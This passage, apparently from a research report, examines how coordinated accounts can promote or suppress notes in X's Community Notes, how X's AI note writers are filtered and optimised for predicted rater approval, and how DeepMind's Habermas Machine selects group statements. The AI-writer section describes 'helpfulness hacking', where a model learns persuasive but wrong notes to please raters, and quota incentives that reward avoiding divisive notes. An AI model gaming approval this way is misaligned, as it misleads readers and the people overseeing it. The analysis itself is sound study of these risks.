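However, the study tests only the core formula, on a fixed set of ratings. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks work best against a group that reuses its accounts, so they protect better against a long campaign than against a single attack. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale, but this adds little protection because the fake accounts are already on both sides. Once promoted,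 a note would attract ratings from ordinary contributors, and those ratings might remove it.

On the other hand, the researchers looked for the best ratings one at a time instead of searching every combination, so an attacker might need fewer than they calculated. The 10.7% therefore measures how fragile the formula is, not the share of weak notes that a group could get past X's full system. The paper gives no figure for the full system, although X's staff could presumably have estimated one.

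### Voting notes down

Suppressing a note looks considerably easier than promoting one. In his reconstruction of the scorer, Laprevotte added ratings from coordinated accounts that already had rating records to 10,000 pending notes and 10,000 published ones.

| Coordinated accounts (at most) | Pending notes promoted | Published notes suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
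| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

One likely reason is that most published notes score only slightly above the threshold. In the reconstruction, the median note that X published had an intercept of 0.416. The reconstruction is approximate, and the real figures for suppression are probably lower because it leaves out several of X's safeguards and X sometimes lets a displayed note's intercept fall to 0.39 before removing it. But even if the true figures were half as high, five accounts could remove a third of published notes.

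Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied suppression on a much larger scale. They ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do with real notes. Some of the raters voted down any helpful note that leaned a particular way and otherwise rated honestly.

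When about 20% of raters were saboteurs, the algorithm withheld every helpful note they targeted, while the notes they left alone were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised, or rated notes from only one side, as few as 5% of raters acting as saboteurs could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. X's filter, which removes raters who often disagree with the provisional verdicts, worked while saboteurs were rare. Once there were enough of them, they changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer flagged them as outliers.

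These percentages are shares of all raters. X's data for June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5–20% would be roughly 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. Selvam and colleagues test whether fewer than ten well-placed ratings could get a single real note promoted. Truong and colleagues use invented ratings and measure the suppression of a whole class of notes.

The two results are more compatible than they look. The invented notes averaged 92 ratings each, so 5–20% of raters means about 5 to 18 hostile ratings per note. A group targeting only a few notes could supply that many with a small number of accounts, though it probably couldn't also corrupt the filter.

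In the simulation, the algorithm withheld 30–40% of the helpful notes even without saboteurs, polarisation or one-sided rating. Results on X may differ, because the simulated raters follow a simple formula and real people's biases are hard to reduce to one number.

### What journalists have documented

During Britain's 2024 general election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The accounts often submitted notes arguing that a post needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and voted down 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two of the five were active almost only during the election. Indicator examined 84 posts by the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts, and found that an unusually high proportion of the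 notes shown on them had later disappeared.

The repeated wording and near-uniform votes are good evidence of coordination, but it is harder to know how much difference the five accounts made. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts and on posts from accounts with many followers are especially likely to disappear anyway, and many ordinary Conservatives may have disliked these notes. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. The group also failed to remove some notes, and some of its objections were correct.

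Laprevotte's simulation makes it plausible that five accounts could have had a substantial effect. Accounts can block a note by making one side's rejection look stronger than it is, so these five would not have needed to pose as people with differing views.

A group can also recruit real people. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as not helpful. The note had reached Rated Helpful status within about three hours and lost it roughly a day later. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and one other, but could not show that the subscribers caused the note to disappear. Such appeals take almost no effort, and checking phone numbers would not stop them because real people respond to them.

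### How random sampling raises the price

X responded to the findings of Selvam and colleagues with a defence based on population-sampled ratings, which it requests from randomly chosen contributors. X chooses which notes to ask about, so attackers cannot pick their targets as they can with ordinary ratings. X calculates a second score from the sampled ratings alone, and if this differs too much from the usual score, the note cannot become Rated Helpful.

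Suppose X asks a sample of 1% of contributors to rate a particular note. To have ten accounts in the sample on average, an attacker needs about 1,000 accounts, which raises the monthly bill for phone numbers from $30 to $3,000. In general, the attacker needs 1/s times as many accounts, where s is the fraction of contributors in the sample. The 1% is an illustration, and Selvam and colleagues do not give X's actual rate.

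A hundredfold increase would stop a hobbyist, but $3,000 is not much for a government. An attacker could also use the same accounts on many notes if X failed to detect them. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down. Nothing ties that network to Community Notes, and many of its accounts might not have qualified as contributors, but some operators clearly run so many accounts that 1,000 is a small number to them. Attackers also have more reason than ordinary contributors to answer every request, which would give them a disproportionate share of the sampled ratings.

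The sample can also be too small to use. Laprevotte compared two sets of about 11,500 unpublished notes each and counted a note only if it had at least three population-sampled ratings. In one set 5.5% of notes qualified, and in the other 28.8% did. X can collect more ratings during the delay before a note appears, but lowering the sampling rate, which makes attacks harder, also leaves fewer ratings to use.

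A more serious weakness is that the defence, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only stop notes from appearing. It doesn't protect a good note that a group has voted down, although suppression seems to be the easier attack and is what both groups of journalists found. X could also use the same comparison to keep displaying a note that randomly chosen raters still like.

### What other defences cost

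Most other ways of making promotion harder also slow down good notes. X could raise the threshold or require more ratings, but notes already arrive after most people have seen the post. According to a NewsGuard study reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections that NewsGuard examined. We don't know how many of those claims went unflagged because of safeguards against manipulation, but it would be hard to justify adding more delay to a system that already misses so many.

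Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive and exclude some honest contributors, such as people who cannot get a number from an approved phone company. Puzzles that block automated voting would also deter some volunteers. X could add more dimensions to the viewpoint scale, so attackers would have to imitate more kinds of disagreement. But Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style, which is not the kind of difference bridging is meant to overcome.

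Excluding suspicious raters could also exclude genuine supporters of a party, because they rate alike too. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in published notes from one side. In their simulation, the publication rate for targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%. But X would need a reliable way to tell which side a note was on, and the same attack makes the algorithm worse at that.

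Protecting against one attack can weaken protection against another. When Laprevotte added his precedent rule to X's core scorer, the share of published notes that a single account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%. But the share of pending notes that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%. An extra safety margin reduced that share to 11.9%, though it also blocked almost half the additional notes that the rule would have published.

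Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose a defence that could make notes appear sooner. Their model gives more influence to raters whose past ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, tracked the notes' estimated quality. They tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy, though they measured each model's accuracy against its own later estimates.

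They also simulated groups of 10 to 80 established raters voting down good notes from the other side. Their model reduced the average squared change in the attacked notes' scores by 8–39%. The typical change, measured as the square root of that average, was only about 4–22% smaller, so the model would weaken an attack without stopping it. An attacker could also build a good reputation through honest ratings, then use it to influence a few important notes.

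The reputations also raise a question of fairness. Goyal and colleagues argue that it is normal to give accurate people more weight in Community Notes because the system is a way of pooling information, not an election. But their model has no known answers to check raters against, so an expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss will gain influence only if the others eventually agree.

### Does publishing the code help attackers more than defenders?

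An attacker can use X's public code and ratings to estimate where accounts and notes sit on the scale and to rehearse an attack in private. Selvam and colleagues say that the necessary model costs almost nothing, and that X cannot raise that cost much without giving up some of its openness. X releases the ratings 48 hours late, which helps a little because attackers have to predict the latest scores instead of looking them up.

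The same openness made most of the research on these weaknesses possible. Truong and colleagues studied X because neither Meta nor TikTok gives outsiders access to its data or algorithms. Laprevotte used X's public data to design alternatives, as did Goyal and colleagues. The ICML study may not have depended on this openness, since X's employees could have found the flaw without publishing anything. But X put its defence in place before the paper came out and added it to the public code, so outsiders can examine it too.

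Secrecy would make attacks harder, but it would not remove the weakness. The basic method has been public since 2022, and anyone with a few accounts can learn something by watching which notes appear. The five accounts in Britain mostly voted notes down, which takes no knowledge of the code. A closed system would also make it harder for journalists and researchers to notice such a campaign. The Oversight Board has warned Meta that notes could become "a vector for manipulation" in countries where disinformation networks control many accounts. Outside scrutiny would be especially useful in those countries.

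Openness most weakens defences that depend on a hidden rule, such as a secret limit on how similar two accounts' ratings may be. Random sampling does not need a hidden rule, because an attacker can read all the code and still not know which contributors X will ask about the next note.

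## AI note writers on X: optimising for predicted approval

By June 2026, one AI system run by X was writing more than half of the notes that Community Notes displayed. Volunteers still decide which notes appear by rating them. But the system writes thousands of notes a week, so it has to choose which posts to check and which drafts to show the volunteers, and it chooses mostly by predicting what they will approve.

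### Anyone may write, only people rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people and language models submit notes to the same pool, and that only people rate them. The team, which included researchers from MIT and members of X's Community Notes staff, argued that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so software could do the research and drafting without any loss of legitimacy.

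Li and colleagues also proposed training models on the ratings. One model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, and the bridging formula would turn those predictions into an expected note intercept. They would then train the writing model to produce drafts with higher expected intercepts. This training would use predicted ratings instead of real ones, which are already a proxy.

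Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle into one bland, inoffensive style. They add that volunteers might receive more notes than they can rate, and that human writers might lose interest.

### Admission and the quota

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X.

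A new AI writer must pass three tests on its latest 50 notes before volunteers see any of its work. The links must work in at least 95% of the notes, and a classifier must find no abuse in at least 98%. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest-scoring fifth of past Rated Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest-scoring twentieth. X therefore filters AI writers by predicted approval before anyone has rated their notes, though the filter is not severe. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion test, and 32 published notes for rating.

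After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Rated Helpful − Rated Not Helpful) / all counted notes

A writer with 16 helpful, 6 unhelpful and 78 undecided notes has a hit rate of (16 − 6)/100, or 10%. X calculates the rate over the past 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalising writers for choosing obscure posts. It also calculates a rate over the last 100 notes and uses the higher of the two.

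| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A writer also cannot write more notes in a day than five times its daily average over the past month, and a run of unhelpful verdicts cuts its quota to five notes a day or two. These standards are demanding. On a similar count, 10.4% of people's notes are Rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would normally get five notes a day.

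The quota gives writers a reason to avoid notes that will stay undecided. Suppose a writer has a hit rate of 20% on 100 counted notes. If it adds ten accurate notes on a divisive subject, and they attract plenty of ratings but stay undecided, its hit rate falls to 20/110, or 18.2%, and its quota drops from 500 to about 390. Ten false notes that stayed undecided would lower both by the same amount.

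### From 683,000 posts to 946 published notes

The Community Writer is X's own AI writer. It is open-source, and it uses the same public interface and follows the same rules as everyone else's. It finds posts through feeds of content that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or, for example, by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The largest feed is open only to writers with a strong record. In June 2026, the Community Writer handled that feed as follows:

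| Step | What decides | Posts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the feed | Users' requests and questions | 682,889 |
| Choosing posts | A model that predicts whether a note would be Rated Helpful | 116,649 |
| Drafting | Two language models, which may decline to write | 76,787 |
| Rejecting drafts | Several models, most of which predict approval | 8,981 |
| Rating | Volunteers, unless another model deletes the note first | 946 |

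The model that chooses posts uses their text, how much attention they are getting, and how notes on the same author's earlier posts fared. It also drops posts that too few people will see, because a note generally needs about ten ratings to become Rated Helpful. Of the posts on which people had written a Rated Helpful note, 73.4% were in the feed, but only 55.8% remained after this step. The model had mistakenly dropped nearly a quarter of the posts in the feed on which a human writer succeeded.

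Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts, and each writes up to three drafts. X gave one version extra training on what people had previously found helpful. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, so predicted approval affects the wording as well as the subject. Either version can decline to write a draft if it decides that a post needs no correction or cannot find good enough sources.

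Most drafts are rejected at this stage. One model rejects drafts that it predicts raters will dislike, but applies a looser standard when more users have asked for a note. Another compares each draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, and rejects drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake. A third checks the evidence. For example, if a note says that a photograph is old, the cited page must show the same photograph. The Community Writer may try again after a rejection if more users question the post.

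After a note is submitted, another model checks its incoming ratings every minute. The model counts how many came from each side of the viewpoint scale and from the middle, checks the reasons raters gave, and deletes the note if it predicts the note will fail. It normally waits for five ratings but can act on three if its confidence is high enough. It can therefore delete a note before X's scoring algorithm has enough ratings to determine the note's status.

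Early deletion also protects a writer's quota. If the writer with 16 helpful and 6 unhelpful notes had deleted the six before their verdicts, those notes would still have counted in the total but would not have been subtracted from the helpful ones. The writer's hit rate would have been 16%, and its quota 260 notes a day instead of 50. Early deletion also saves volunteers from wasting time on bad notes. But it might make it easier for a coordinated group to remove a good AI note, since three hostile ratings might be enough. Miller and colleagues report no test of this.

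### What the June figures measure

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Rated Helpful. Its notes received 55% of all views of Rated Helpful notes but used only 22% of volunteers' ratings. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who were assessing their own system. Outsiders can check the counts, but interpreting them is harder.

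The share of ratings is low partly because deleted notes stop collecting them. Deletion does save ratings, which matters in a system where 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten. The high success rate partly reflects the choice of posts, and Miller and colleagues say they did not control for differences between the feeds that AI writers use. They also report that the daily number of Rated Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the programme may have contributed.

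Among posts with a Rated Helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write their own. That may often be right, but perhaps nobody would have written a note on those posts anyway, or people have got used to leaving the job to software.

Outsiders took a while to learn who was behind these notes. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of visible notes so far that month. It described them as anonymous bots and said that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October, DiResta (2026) had reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers. Running several accounts presumably also helps with the quota. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes on nearly 1,400 posts a day, almost three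 times the limit for a single writer.

According to Miller and colleagues, Community Notes was founded on the principle that "users, not the platform or an AI," control which notes appear. Users still have the final vote, but the platform now runs the scoring algorithm, sets the quotas and writes most of the notes that pass.

### Do people prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and reported the results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Both had worked with X's staff on the 2025 proposal, so they are not complete outsiders, but they did not help build the Community Writer. Their system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they compared these with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

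The AI's notes became Rated Helpful less often than human notes (13.1% compared with 18.0%), but they were at a disadvantage. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and X's scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker tried several ways around this problem. When they looked at individual ratings, AI notes did better across the political spectrum:

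| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Other comparisons suggest a smaller advantage for AI notes. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones. Among notes written within half an hour of each other, 21.6% of the AI notes and 20.7% of the human ones reached Rated Helpful status, but that comparison included only 102 AI notes. When the same person rated both kinds on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

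This is good evidence that a competent AI writer can match the average human writer's ratings, and perhaps slightly exceed them. It doesn't show that AI is better at deciding what needs correcting. The system had declined to write on more than a third of the posts it retrieved, so the comparison covers only posts it had chosen. Even then, when raters gave a note less than full marks, they called it unnecessary in 36.6% of cases for AI notes, often because the AI had taken a joke literally, and in 25.7% of cases for human notes.

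R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much larger AI advantage. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes became Rated Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human ones. But the study compared all notes on X rather than notes on the same posts, and people write about many posts that hardly anyone sees. Li and Bakker's comparison is therefore the better guide to writing quality.

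Neither study measured accuracy. Li and Bakker found that raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for their sources and neutral language. Among raters who gave less than full marks, 24.0% called the AI note incorrect and 22.6% called the human note incorrect, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer raters gave AI notes less than full marks, so the slightly higher percentage doesn't imply that AI notes are less accurate. These results suggest that the AI's advantage comes more from tone and sourcing than from getting the facts right more often.

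### Collaborative notes: people suggest, Grok rewrites

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts when an experienced writer flags a post. Contributors rate the note and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to publish a new version.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of notes written up to early May, covering 10,600 posts. They used a language model to sort the suggestions by type and judge which ones had made it into the next version. Criticisms of sources were adopted 37.7% of the time and editorial changes 31.3%, compared with 4% for objections to using AI at all and 1.2% for opinions based on personal values. This is mostly what one would want from a fact-checking tool, but it leaves the model writing the notes to decide which objections count.

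About a fifth of suggestions concerned whether the post needed a note or whether the note followed the programme's policies. The system rarely acted on these, but when it did, the note's score rose about as much (0.086) as when it accepted a challenge to the note's main claim (0.085). The estimates come from only 285 revisions, but they fit the other evidence that AI writers are weakest at judging when a correction is needed.

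The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful. But only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so some of the improvement may come from a change in who rated the notes. A fairer test would show the old and new versions to randomly chosen raters at the same time.

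Giving people more influence over the text has not yet produced many notes that the public can see. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Rated Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had just five, even counting everyone who rated any of its versions, and those raters were more polarised than usual. The other notes may also have been written for easier posts, since 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note.

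### Are people still in charge?

When X announced AI writers, it said "Humans still in charge", Indicator reported. Raters don't approve every note the software proposes. Even after its filtering, only about one in ten of the posts on which the Community Writer proposed a note ended up with one that was Rated Helpful. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note which stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was by then serving a second term. Raters kept the note from appearing. People can also write notes on any post, and 30% of posts with a Rated Helpful note had no AI proposal.

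A note can do harm without approval, though. CJR also reports that an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated MSNBC's new footage of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later deleted. A person could have made the same mistake, but AI writers produce far more drafts that someone might screenshot.

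The models clearly shape what raters see. It is harder to establish whether they keep out true notes that one side would dislike, because X's evaluation cannot detect this. When Miller and colleagues test the model that chooses posts, they count dropping a post as correct if no note on it became Rated Helpful. Dropping a post therefore counts as correct even when an accurate note would have failed because one side voted it down.

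The models learn from the outcomes of a system that withholds most notes on divisive political subjects, probably including many accurate ones, so a model that predicts those outcomes well should learn to avoid such subjects. AI writers do still write about politics, and R Street Institute found that 15.8% of their political notes became Rated Helpful, against 5.7% of human ones. But these figures cover only the notes that AI writers chose to submit, not any they discarded.

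X could measure how often its models wrongly predict rejection by submitting a random sample of the drafts they discard for rating. In June, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 67,800 posts in the largest feed without submitting any of them at that stage. A 1% sample would be about 680 notes. At ten ratings each, they would need 6,800 ratings, while volunteers gave roughly five million a month in the period R Street Institute studied. Fact-checkers who didn't know which drafts the models had discarded could then judge whether the notes were true. This would show whether the models were discarding accurate notes about one party much more often than accurate notes about the other. X could also test the deletion model by leaving up a random sample of the notes it selects for deletion. The Community Writer already decides at random when to submit a second draft, so this would not be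 a big technical change.

Better ratings cannot rule out helpfulness hacking, because raters fooled by a persuasive note will not mark it as incorrect. Experts would instead have to check the accuracy of notes from successive versions of the same AI writer. If approval kept rising while accuracy stayed flat or fell, the training would be teaching the model to please raters.

By March 2026 there was little sign that AI was driving human writers away. R Street Institute found that people were still writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. AI output has grown a great deal since then, so the question is still open. A later fall in human notes would not show that AI was the cause, because Indicator found that the number of people writing notes each month was already declining during 2025, mostly before AI writers arrived. X could test this by withholding AI notes from randomly chosen posts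 and counting how many people wrote notes there. The test would also show how many of the posts with only AI notes would have had no notes without AI.

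## The Habermas Machine: writing the statement a group is predicted to endorse

X's AI writer predicts whether contributors in general will approve of a note. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine predicts each group member's response separately, and uses these predictions to choose a statement for the whole group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on political questions with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The machine's target is a statement of the group's common ground. The proxy is endorsement, which a model predicts before the members report it themselves.

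The machine takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. Group members who use the machine never talk to one another, though, and critics doubt that the process counts as deliberation.

### From private opinions to a group statement

A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion, and the opinions average 65 words. A language model then drafts 16 possible group statements based on all the opinions. For the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and trained it further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

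A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. This is a personalised reward model, which predicts how much a particular person would endorse a particular statement. It takes one member's opinion and one draft, and gives the draft a score. If a member's scores for two drafts are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the member prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

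Equal scores therefore mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. The researchers trained the model by adjusting its scores to fit the choices of earlier participants.

The machine converts each member's scores into a ranking and holds a simulated election. It repeats the whole process several times, and the members rank the winning drafts themselves. A second election uses these real rankings to pick one statement, and each member writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the best revised statement and the best original one. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

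### How one wrong prediction can change the statement

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats each of the others wins. Suppose two members rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Suppose also that the reward model gets the fifth member's ranking slightly wrong and predicts A, B, C.

| Comparison | True rankings | With the wrong prediction |
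|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| Winner | B | A |

With the true rankings, B wins, although only one member ranks it first. The wrong prediction about how one member ranks one pair of drafts makes A win instead, even though three of the five members prefer B to A. Members rank only the drafts that win simulated elections, so their real rankings can correct this mistake only if a draft like B wins one of the others.

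Converting scores into rankings also discards information about how confident the model was. A lead of 0.04 points for A over B means a 51% chance that the fifth member prefers A, yet it counts as much as a lead that means a 99% chance. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the election could account for this uncertainty. It also warns that the model may make more mistakes about people who write non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. Those people would then have less say over the result, even though the election counts everyone equally.

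Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then also counts indirect wins, and a chain of wins is as strong as the smallest majority in it. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of 5, so A wins. The method is also useful when one model has written all 16 drafts, because it prevents near-identical drafts from splitting their supporters' votes, as the two floors of the Chinese restaurant did in Conitzer and colleagues' example.

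### Rankings or scores

An earlier version of the system used the predicted scores themselves. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, combined them with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted levels of agreement, and α sets how heavily W penalises inequality between them. When α is 0, W is the average, the utilitarian version. When α is 1, the formula changes to the nth root of the product of the scores, much as the bridging rule in the ten-rater example multiplied the two camps' shares. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. That version is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat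 the worst-off person.

For example, a group of five might choose between statements P and Q:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, out of 10 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
| Average (α = 0) | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Root of the product (α = 1) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 2 | 6 |
| Members who prefer it | 4 | 1 |

P wins on the average and on rankings, and Q wins on the other two. Rankings don't show that the fifth member strongly dislikes P while the other four would be fairly content with Q.

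In return, rankings give people less reason to exaggerate. If members reported their own scores, the fifth could claim 0 for P and 10 for Q, which would bring the averages to 7.2 for P and 7.6 for Q, and Q would win. The lowest-score rule is even easier to exploit, since any of the other four could block Q by giving it a 0. With rankings, the fifth member already puts Q first, so exaggerating how much they prefer it would not change their ranking.

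Members can still misreport a ranking. In the example with drafts A, B and C, suppose one of the two people who rank A first falsely puts B last. Each draft then wins one comparison and loses one, all by 3 to 2, so B's win becomes a three-way tie. Members of a Habermas Machine group can't enter rankings in the simulated election, but they can write an opinion more extreme than the one they hold, which may change both the drafts and the predictions. Tessler and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that the system assumes members are sincere, and call for tests of what happens when members aren't.

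The choice of welfare function made little difference in practice. In an appendix, Bakker and colleagues compared the utilitarian, product and lowest-score versions. Each should have picked the statements that did best by its own measure, but none reliably did. The utilitarian version's statements even pleased the least satisfied member more than the lowest-score version's did. Bakker and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian version was already winning over dissenters. The lowest-score version may also have done worse because it depends on the prediction for one person, so a single error can spoil the choice. The groups had only four or five members, and the welfare function might matter more in a large group with a settled majority.

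### What the 2024 experiments found

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 of the 5,734 participants. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but the researchers trained them and promised a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

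A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of trained amateurs. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the machine does somewhat better than a trained amateur, and takes seconds instead of minutes. We can't tell from the experiment how it compares with a professional mediator who can ask questions.

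Much of the machine's success comes from how it selects among drafts. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. The 2022 results also support this. On questions that divided the group, the full system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds. Without the selection step, the same drafting model did so in 31.9% of rounds, no better than an ordinary Chinchilla model with a suitable prompt.

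The critiques helped too. Members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of final choices. People might simply favour a text they have worked on for longer, so the researchers ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. Participants ranked statements based on those critiques above statements the machine generated without them.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides' shares, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

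This convergence may not require an AI. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Also, the 372 people in the comparison group wrote no critiques, so they may have thought less about each question. Less division is not necessarily an improvement, since a group can converge on a mistake. On questions that divided the group, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20–26%.

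To measure whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. They placed each opinion and statement on a line between the two possible answers to the question. If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave minorities this weight on average, which matched their average share of the group, 29%. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share.

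This is evidence that the machine does not simply side with the majority. But the measure captures only which way a statement leans, and a statement can lean towards the minority without including any of the minority's reasons. A vague statement would probably also land near the middle of the line, and so be scored as giving the minority extra weight.

The most realistic test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited them to match the British population. In three weekly sessions in 2023, they discussed the same nine questions in separate groups, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally hear. The groups again became less divided, and on some questions they moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to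 enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

Since all the groups used the same model, it could have shifted their views in the same direction. The researchers checked whether groups' views shifted more when their statements leaned more to one side, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.152). That is somewhat reassuring, but the test could have missed a small effect, which would matter if a government used one model to consult millions of people.

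### Agreement without argument

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine leaves out the most important part of deliberation. Deliberative democrats want citizens to justify their views to one another in public and to reconsider what they want in light of other people's reasons. People who use the machine write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to answer anyone else's argument. The software treats their preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them.

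Palomo Hernández also thinks that the designers misread Habermas. In Palomo Hernández's reading, people should enter a discussion willing to reach agreement, but the discussion can end in disagreement without having failed, and its conclusions must remain open to challenge. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to the summary in Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another.

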